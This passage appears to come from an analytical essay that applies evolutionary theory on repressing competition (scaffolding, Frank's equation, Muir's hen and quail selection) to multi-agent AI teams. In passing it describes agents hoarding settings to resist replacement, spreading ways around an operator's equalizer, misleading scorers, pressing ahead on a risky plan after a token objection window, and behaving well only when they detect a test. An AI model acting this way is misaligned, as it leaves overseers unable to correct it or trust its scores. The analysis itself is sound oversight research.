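Agents got in each other's way when they shared scarce resources. Some overwrote files that others were using, and one group's jobs blocked another's place in a queue. Over a few days the agents developed rules for putting work on hold and vetoing plans, and some began to sign their messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. These rules resemble policing, but they worked unevenly. One agent announced a high-stakes plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did.

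### Ecological scaffolding

Biologists have faced a similar problem in explaining the origin of multicellular life. The earliest groups of cells could not reproduce as groups, so natural selection among groups could not yet have given them that ability. Black, Bourrat and Rainey (2020), in *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality*, proposed that the environment could have supplied it.

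If food occurs in scattered patches and cells rarely move between them, the cells in a patch multiply until the food is gone, and then all die except any that have reached a fresh patch. Groups therefore begin and end, and some start more new groups than others, even though no cell has a trait for forming groups. Selection can then favor cells that help their group colonize new patches, for instance by growing more slowly so that the food lasts longer. Biologists call this kind of environment an ecological scaffold. Black and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which researchers kept lineages of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in separate glass vessels. A lineage could persist only by repeatedly completing a life cycle in which one phase resembled a body and another resembled reproductive cells.

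*Individuality Through Ecology* points out that other organisms, not just the physical environment, can act as a scaffold. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* considers scaffolds that people build on purpose and suggests they could be relevant to partnerships between people and AI. By the same reasoning, an operator could be the scaffold for teams of agents, and this is the best answer to the objection that such teams have no fitness.

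Suppose an operator has enough computing power for 20 teams, and ten of them follow a rule that members share what they find. Each week the operator shuts down the ten lowest-scoring teams and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the other ten. If seven of the ten best teams have the sharing rule and their copies keep it, the number of teams with the rule rises from 10 to 14. Each of the ten best teams becomes two teams the next week, and the rest leave none. Members cannot leave more copies than their teammates, because the operator copies or discards the whole team. Teams in this arrangement have a fitness by either measure, although they did nothing to create the arrangement.

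Few of these conditions hold automatically. The operator has to keep teams distinct, because if it gives a successful file to every team at once, the teams stop differing and selection between them stops. The number of teams has to be limited, so that some end and others replace them. New teams have to resemble the ones they came from, with some differences, and those differences have to affect how many successors each team leaves. This has to continue for many rounds. The archives of coding agents described earlier meet several of these conditions, but they copy single agents, not teams.

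Scaffolding also raises the question of what happens when the operator changes its methods. Doulcier and colleagues studied this with particles that had evolved under a scaffold. When each particle had a fixed chance of dividing rather than leaving, that chance evolved to suit the new conditions. When particles could respond to the number of others in their patch, a trait that had evolved under the scaffold could persist after the scaffold was removed. For this to happen, both that trait and the one it replaced must be stable without the scaffold. The earlier trait must also be unstable under the scaffold, and the scaffold must last long enough for the population to settle on the new trait once the scaffold is gone.

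Something similar might happen with agents if the operator goes back to copying the files of the individual agents that score highest. A rule to share findings with everyone would then probably disappear, because an agent that kept its own findings and used everyone else's would score higher. A rule to share only with agents that share in return might survive if most agents already had it, since an agent that shared nothing would receive no findings. But no rule can keep its frequency in the population if the operator rewrites every file to suit itself.

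*Scaffolding individuality* describes the philosopher Pierrick Bourrat's distinction between groups that merely resemble evolutionary individuals and groups that are individuals in the full sense. Full individuals have heritable differences in fitness and an internal mechanism, such as policing, that keeps them together. A team whose operator does all the copying and equalizing can have the heritable differences without the internal mechanism. An operator can therefore give teams a fitness, but repression models that explain how members come to police each other would not apply to those teams, because the operator does the equalizing.

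### Selection by persistence

A team might also adapt without being copied. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) argues that selection requires neither a population nor reproduction. Arthur's example is a lock with 23 wheels, each with 26 letters. A person who spun all the wheels once a second would need around 10²⁵ years to hit a particular phrase. If each wheel stayed fixed once it showed the right letter, the person would expect to finish within about ten minutes, using one lock that is never copied.

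Arthur gives three conditions for this process. The features of a thing must vary randomly, some of its states must last longer than others, and the variation must not be so great that it destroys earlier gains. Lewontin's conditions are a special case in which the thing is a whole population and its state is the population's mix of traits. Arthur also applies the idea to a very old grove of aspens that spreads through its roots, and to the balance of males and females within a single population.

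An operator could do the same with one team of agents by keeping it for a year, making a small random change to the team's instructions every week, and reversing any change that lowers its score. The team would improve without any offspring members or offspring teams. This resembles Rainey's persistence without descent, and in Price's equation the whole improvement would count as transmission.

Arthur distinguishes this from a sieve, which only filters what is already there. An operator is using a sieve if it starts with 100 configurations and shuts down the worst one every week without altering the rest. The last configuration left will be no better than the best of the original 100.

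One could try to rebuild the repression models with persistence in place of descendants. A member's fitness would be how long it lasted before the operator replaced it, and a group's would be how long it lasted before the operator closed the team. Members could still compete. For example, an agent that kept important settings only in its own files would be hard to replace, even if this slowed its teammates down. If the operator always kept or replaced the whole team together, hoarding the settings would no longer help the agent outlast its teammates. But it might make the whole team harder to replace, so the team would last longer whether or not the operator wanted it to.

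It is also unclear how much selection by persistence explains. Okasha and Bourrat have both objected that it describes nothing interesting. Arthur replies that the greater worry may be that it describes too many things, including the training of neural networks, because weights that fit the data badly change more than weights that fit it well. But the first condition requires random variation, and in gradient descent only the choice of training examples is random, since the direction in which to move the weights is calculated from those examples.

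Arthur denies that learning French is cumulative selection, because nobody learns it by speaking random gibberish until French people reply. The same reasoning seems to exclude gradient descent, and it would exclude most changes to a team of agents. An engineer usually rewrites a team's instructions because she expects the new version to work better. If she is usually right, most of the improvement comes from her judgment rather than from how long each version lasts.

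## What changes when the equalizer is an outside designer

A team of AI agents rarely has to repress competition among its own members. The operator decides how much computing time each agent gets and whose files to copy, and the developer decides what to reward in training. In Frank's equation, the members repress competition themselves, lose some fitness by doing so, and pass the tendency on to their descendants. Biologists have also studied intermediate cases, where one powerful party controls competition among weaker ones.

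### Hosts that control their symbionts

Many organisms carry symbionts, smaller organisms that live inside them and often help them. Symbionts have their own genes and reproduce separately, so those inside one host compete to reach the next host, and the competition can harm the host they share. Frank calls a host's control over them domestication. (Boudry and Friederich use the word more broadly, for human control over which AI systems reproduce.)

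Some symbionts move through the host's body toward places where they can pass to other hosts, and this can disrupt the host's development. A host that stops them is healthier right away, so selection can directly favor stopping them.

A host can also pass on symbionts at random. Symbionts would then gain nothing by competing, and over many generations they might compete less and put the saved effort into helping the host. But the first host to do this gets no benefit, because its own symbionts haven't had time to evolve. According to Frank, selection favors such a control only if groups of hosts compete with each other over a period long enough for the symbionts to evolve. A developer, by contrast, can adopt a control that brings no immediate benefit because it expects a better model next year.

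Some insects may come close to such a lottery. Mothers usually pass helpful symbionts on in their eggs. If only a few symbionts, chosen at random early in the host's development, can enter the eggs, the rest can help their relatives among those few only by helping the host have more offspring. Frank found anecdotal support in Paul Buchner's survey of insect symbionts. Buchner described a common trend of hosts restricting transmission to smaller groups of symbionts in particular parts of the body, though not all insects do this.

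An operator could copy the idea by drawing lots at the start of a job to decide which agent's files the next team will use. Nothing an agent did to its teammates during the job could then improve its chances, and the operator would not have to watch for cheating. But the survival of useful discoveries would also depend on luck. If one agent in ten found a better way to work, the next team would have only a one in ten chance of inheriting it.

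Hosts can also prevent different lines of symbionts from mixing, which raises relatedness. Each leafcutter ant colony grows a single strain of fungus for food. Mixed strains might compete and produce less food. In an experiment Frank describes, groups of ants always tended fungus from their own colony but destroyed the fungus from some other colonies. An operator can prevent mixing much more easily by giving every agent on a team the same file.

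### Why stronger members do more of the policing

Members of a group rarely have equal resources, and Frank extended his equation in 1996 to allow for this. A member's vigor becomes k − ca − dz instead of 1 − ca − dz, where k is the member's resources and the average k is 1. Each unit of policing then uses up a fraction c/k of the member's resources, so a member with twice the average resources gives up half as large a fraction as an average member does for the same amount of policing.

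If we repeat the earlier calculation with k in place of 1, a rare policing member gains when r < 1 − c/k. For example, if c = 0.95 and r = 0.1, an average member would lose by policing, because 0.1 is more than 0.05, but a member with k = 2 would gain, because 0.1 is less than 0.525. This is a rough guide, since Frank had not fully worked out how to interpret relatedness when members adjust their behavior to their resources.

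Small differences in resources can produce large differences in policing. In one of Frank's examples, each unit of policing uses 0.1 units of resources (c = 0.1), half of the members have 7.5 percent more resources than average, and the other half have 7.5 percent less. The richer members police twice as much as the average, and the poorer members don't police at all. If the average level of policing is 0.75, a richer member starts with 1.075, polices at 1.5 and uses 0.15 on policing, which leaves it with 0.925, the same as a poorer member. The richer members therefore use their entire advantage on policing and end up no fitter than the rest, and all members compete equally hard.

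As k becomes very large, c/k approaches zero. A company with far more computing power than its agents use is close to this limit, so enforcement takes very little of its resources. But a strong group member's fitness includes the factor for group success, so its fitness collapses if the group does. A company may lose little if one of its thousands of teams fails, and it may have goals that the team's success doesn't serve.

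### The condition that no longer applies

The condition r < 1 − c compares what a member gives up by policing with what it gets back. If a designer does the policing, the members give up nothing to police, and they have no inherited tendency to police that could spread or die out. A designer can therefore repress competition whether the members are clones or strangers. Relatedness (r) still affects how hard the members compete, and so how much the designer can gain by stopping them.

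The designer has costs and benefits of its own. With d = 0, the average fitness of a group without policing settles at r, and that of a fully policed group is 1. Suppose a fully successful group is worth V to the designer, the group's value is proportional to its fitness, and complete repression costs C. Repression is worthwhile if C < V(1 − r), or

r < 1 − C/V

This looks like Frank's condition, but it counts the designer's money instead of the members' descendants. If a fully successful team of ten unrelated agents is worth $1,000 to the designer, the designer should be willing to pay up to $900. If the team's success is worth nothing to the designer, the designer should pay nothing, however much the members would benefit.

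A designer can also act faster than evolution. Brandvain and Wade found that two-trait populations can take billions of generations to reach Frank's end point, and they trace the delay to the order in which mutations occur. A mutation that would bring policing close to its final level may disappear because competition has not yet reached the level that would make it worthwhile. Mutations can also move a population away from the end point, depending on their order and size, so Brandvain and Wade expect species to differ in how much they compete and police. A designer can set the level of repression at the start, so only competitiveness has to evolve.

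### How members respond to repression they do not pay for

Frank's equation needs only small changes to describe an outside equalizer. A is now a fixed number that the designer chooses, and the members no longer pay the cost ca. If competing is also free (d = 0), a member's fitness is

w = [A + (1 − A)z/Z] × [1 − (1 − A)Z]

Suppose that everyone has the same z and that one member raises its own z slightly. Its share rises at the rate (1 − A)(1 − r)/z, and the group's success falls at the rate (1 − A)r. The share starts at 1 and the group's success at 1 − (1 − A)z, so the gain equals the loss when

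(1 − A)(1 − r)[1 − (1 − A)z]/z = (1 − A)r

The factor 1 − A appears on both sides and cancels. Repression reduces what a member gains by competing, but it also reduces the harm to the group in the same proportion. What remains is the group's success, in square brackets. Repression raises it, which makes a larger share of the group's output more valuable, so members compete harder until the two sides balance again. Solving for z gives the earlier formula for policing held at A, in a simpler form:

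competitiveness = (1 − r)/(1 − A(1 − r))

Average fitness is 1 − (1 − A)z, which becomes

average fitness = r/(1 − A(1 − r))

The table applies these formulas to ten unrelated members (r = 0.1). It also gives average fitness just after the designer imposes repression, when the members still have their old competitiveness of 0.9.

| Repression, A | Average fitness at first | Competitiveness after members respond | Average fitness after members respond |
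|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.64 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 4.74 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 8.26 | 0.92 |

Repressing half of the competition raises fitness from 0.10 to 0.55 at first, but most of the gain disappears as the members respond. A designer who measured fitness before they responded would greatly overestimate the lasting gain. The last steps toward complete repression add the most to the group's eventual fitness. Raising repression from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.39, while raising it from zero to 0.5 adds only 0.08.

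Brandvain and Wade used an explicit genetic model to study a similar case, in which every member polices at the same fixed level and reduces its own fitness by doing so. As policing becomes nearly complete, competitiveness approaches 1/(1 − c) in families of full siblings and 3/(1 − c) in families of half siblings. If policing doesn't reduce fitness (c = 0), these values are 1 and 3, which match the formula above for full siblings (r = 1/2) and half siblings (r = 1/4). They conclude that policing allows more extreme competition to evolve.

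If the designer stops repressing competition, the members keep their new competitiveness. Fitness without repression is 1 − z, which is below zero in every row of the table except the first. Since fitness can't be negative, the group would leave no descendants, whereas a group that had never been repressed would have a fitness of 0.10. Competitiveness exceeds 1 when A is greater than r/(1 − r), which is only 0.11 for ten unrelated members. If r is above 1/2, competitiveness never reaches 1. At r = 0.8, it rises from 0.2 to at most 0.25, so stopping repression would reduce fitness to no lower than 0.75, not much below the original 0.8.

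Reducing repression slowly is safer. If the designer lowered A from 0.9 to 0.8, fitness would fall from 0.53 to 0.05, but the group would survive, and fitness would recover to 0.36 as its members adapted. If the designer went straight to 0.7, the group would leave no descendants.

### When competing has a cost

These results depend heavily on the assumption that competing does not reduce a member's vigor. The next table repeats the calculation with d = 0.1, so that each unit of competitiveness reduces vigor by a tenth. The members still contribute nothing to repression, which is why competitiveness at A = 0.9 is a little higher than in the earlier table, where they did.

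| Repression, A | Competitiveness after members respond | Average fitness | Average fitness just after repression stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.47 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Competitiveness rises to about 1.6 when repression is about two thirds complete and then falls. At A = 0.99, the members have almost stopped competing, and if repression stops, the group still does nine times as well as one that never had repression, until competitiveness evolves again. With free competition, the same change would ruin a group that had reached A = 0.99, and half-complete repression is dangerous in both cases.

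When repression is complete (A = 1) and competing uses up nothing members need, competitiveness no longer affects fitness, so selection neither raises nor lowers it. Members keep whatever competitiveness they had, apart from random changes. If competing used up even a little of what they need, selection would reduce their competitiveness. The hosts that leave transmission to chance depend on this, because otherwise their symbionts would not evolve to compete less.

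If agents have limited computing time, competing leaves them less time to work. If the operator gives them as much as they want, competing takes almost nothing away from their work. A developer can also make competing less worthwhile by penalizing it when they detect it.

### Which AI systems could respond

An AI model with fixed weights, whose instances save no files, can't evolve in response to repression. The initial fitness column would therefore continue to apply, and repressing half of the competition would keep the group's fitness at 0.55. If the repression stopped, fitness would return to 0.10, the same as before it began. Even a weak equalizer is therefore useful for such a system.

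An instance can still change its behavior during a job. Frank cites models in which symbionts compete harder when they detect other genetic lines nearby, which is a response to the situation, not evolution. Similarly, an agent might read that the scheduler divides half of the computing time evenly and compete harder for the other half. It could do this within minutes, but by default the next instance would have to work it out again.

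Agents that save files can pass on instructions for getting around the equalizer. If the operator copies the files of the agents that seem most successful, those instructions will spread. Competition among the files then resembles the members' evolution in the equation, though the files may change too quickly or unpredictably for competitiveness to settle at the values in the tables.

Training can also produce the response, even when all the agents have the same weights. Suppose a developer trains a model on jobs that ten of its instances share, rewards each agent according to the fitness formula, and credits each agent's behavior only with its own reward. When one agent competes harder, it raises the group's average competitiveness by a tenth of its own increase, because the other nine act separately. One member of a group of ten unrelated animals has the same effect, so training would push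 the model toward the competitiveness in the tables for r = 0.1. If the developer instead credited each agent's behavior with the group's total reward, the gains from taking a larger share would cancel, and training would reduce competitiveness to zero.

This prediction comes from a simple equation. Real agents have many ways to compete, and training may never find some of them or may stop before competitiveness settles. But the prediction gives developers a reason to avoid training agents under strong but incomplete repression and then selling them to customers who run them without it. Those customers would be in the position of the group whose repression has just stopped. Agents that never trained under the equalizer would be safer in that setting, and so would agents that were also penalized for competing during training.

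Giving every agent the same reward whatever it does would not help, because any competitiveness that the model had learned earlier would remain.

### Writing traits and choosing whole groups

Unlike any member of a group, a designer can change a trait directly, by rewriting the agents' instructions or by training the model on examples of fair behavior. This is transmission in Price's equation, and it can work in a single round.

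A developer's change to a model lasts only if selection doesn't undo it. Suppose selection raises the model's competitiveness by 0.1 each round, and retraining then removes a quarter of the total. Competitiveness settles at 0.3 after each retraining and returns to 0.4 before the next. Retraining that removes a larger share would lower both numbers, and so would removing the reward for competing.

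A designer can also choose whole groups. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment, begun in 1982, that bred White Leghorn hens for life in shared cages. The cages held nine birds each, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*. Hens in such cages peck and sometimes kill each other, so farmers often trim their beaks. Muir kept hens with the same father together and selected or rejected each group as a whole. He also kept an unselected line of hens in cages of their own.

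| Selected hens in shared cages | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen originally housed | 91 | 237 |
| Share of days on which a hen laid | 52% | 68% |

The death rates are for the second and sixth generations. By the sixth, the selected hens died about as often as unselected hens that lived alone (9.1 percent), and most of the improvement in survival had come by the third. Muir suggested that these hens might no longer need beak trimming. The control hens lived alone, so the comparison doesn't measure how unselected hens would have done in shared cages over the same years, but the change is very large for so few generations.

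Beak trimming and Muir's method illustrate two kinds of control. Trimming reduces the harm from pecking but doesn't make hens less inclined to peck, and farmers have to repeat it for every new flock. Muir changed the hens so that they could live together with their beaks intact. Frank's equation with d = 0 is closer to trimming, since the harm falls while the members' competitiveness remains or even grows.

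Breeding from the best individual hens can make survival worse. In *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) recall that this happened when individual selection started from the same stock as group selection. The hens also laid fewer eggs, pecked out more feathers and killed each other more often. A hen can do well in a cage by harming her cage mates, so choosing the best individuals can select for harmful behavior.

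Muir and colleagues then bred quail for their weight at 43 days. Each cage held 16 birds and received a fixed amount of food each day. In one line all the birds in a cage had the same father, and in the other no two did. The researchers selected birds in both lines with the same statistical method, which estimates a bird's genetic value partly from the weights of its relatives. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages, where 6.6 percent of birds died, and by 0.13 grams in the mixed cages, where 8.5 percent died.

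The family cages did better because an aggressive family harmed its own members. The victims' low weights lowered the estimate for the whole family, so the researchers bred fewer of its members. In mixed cages, the same aggression lowered the weights of other families. An operator that judges each agent's file by that agent's results could use the same arrangement. If every agent on a team has the same file, a file that tells agents to hoard computing time will lower its own scores. If the operator mixes files within teams, the hoarding will lower the scores of the teammates' files.

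A bird's effect on any one cage mate was small. The variance in birds' genetic effects on their own weight was 24.60, compared with 1.04 for their effects on each cage mate. But an aggressive bird affects all 15 of its cage mates, so the variance of the total effect is 15² × 1.04, or 234. Agents on large teams may likewise do most of their good or harm through small effects on many others, which individual scores would not measure.

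An outside designer can select on individual and group performance together. Muir and colleagues describe a score that combines a bird's own body weight with the performance of its group. They calculated that selecting on group performance alone would give the fastest response, but that giving group performance a weight of 20 percent would be almost as good. Choosing only whole families leaves a breeder with fewer families, which leads to inbreeding and the loss of useful genes. AI operators can recover lost variants more easily than breeders can, because they can keep every old file. It is unknown whether a weight of 20 percent would be enough for AI teams, because that depends on how strongly the agents affect each other.

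Whole-group selection also has to happen often enough. In Frank's example, cancer cells usually die with their host, but cells divide many times in one lifetime, and the fastest-dividing cells gain on the rest each time. An operator that copied the files of single agents every hour and chose among whole teams once a month would have about 720 rounds of selection within teams for each round between them. Copying only whole teams would avoid this.

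### What the designer measures

Muir's method worked in quail because he and his colleagues recorded the weight of each dead bird as zero. Suppose all 16 birds in one cage live and weigh 200 grams each, while in another cage of 16, four birds die and the other 12 eat the dead birds' food and reach 220 grams each. A breeder who averaged only the survivors would choose the second cage. Counting the dead as zero lowers that cage's average to 165 grams, so the breeder chooses the first.

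A designer of AI teams has to make many such choices and may not know which ones matter. An operator that rates teams by the number of tasks they finish may select teams whose members abandon difficult tasks or create work for other teams. Agents that can't gain at their teammates' expense can still gain together by misleading the scorer. Repressing competition within the team would make this easier, because teammates would have less reason to expose each other.

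When a designer decides which groups have descendants, a group succeeds by doing whatever the designer rewards. A team can be highly cooperative and score well while harming its users, the public or the designer. Repressing competition does not solve this problem or settle who checks the designer.

### Judging by behavior

Even a designer with a good measure sees only what the agents do. Müller and colleagues point out that rare failures are difficult to test for and that a trade-off between usefulness and control makes the risk worse. An operator may face this trade-off with an equalizer. For example, giving every agent equal computing time would prevent hoarding but slow down an agent with a harder task, so the operator has a reason to relax the rule.

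Boudry answers that dog breeders also worked without knowing about genes, and could alter genes directly only after the invention of modern genetic techniques. He concedes that judging AI systems this way is "not without risk", and thinks AI may be returning engineering to an older tradition in which people use things they don't fully understand.

The comparison with dogs is weaker when the designer is also the equalizer. Breeders saw their dogs both on and off the leash. A breeder who saw only muzzled dogs could not tell which ones would bite, and repression similarly hides competitiveness from the designer. With free competition and A = 0.99, competitiveness in the group of ten reaches 8.26, but only 1 percent of it, or 0.08, takes effect. A group with no repression and a competitiveness of 0.08 would look the same to an observer. If repression were removed, the first group would leave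 no descendants, while the second would still have a fitness of 0.92.

A designer can tell these groups apart by switching off the equalizer for some teams in an isolated test and watching what they do. The test should use copies, so that the operator can discard the results without affecting the agents in use. It should also include teams that have never been under the equalizer, to show how much of the competition is a response to repression and how much was present from the beginning.

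Such a test works for dogs because a dog doesn't know the breeder is testing it, but recent AI models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. If an agent behaves well only because it expects the designer to be watching, the designer would see little competition whether the equalizer is on or off, and would wrongly conclude that it could safely remove the equalizer.
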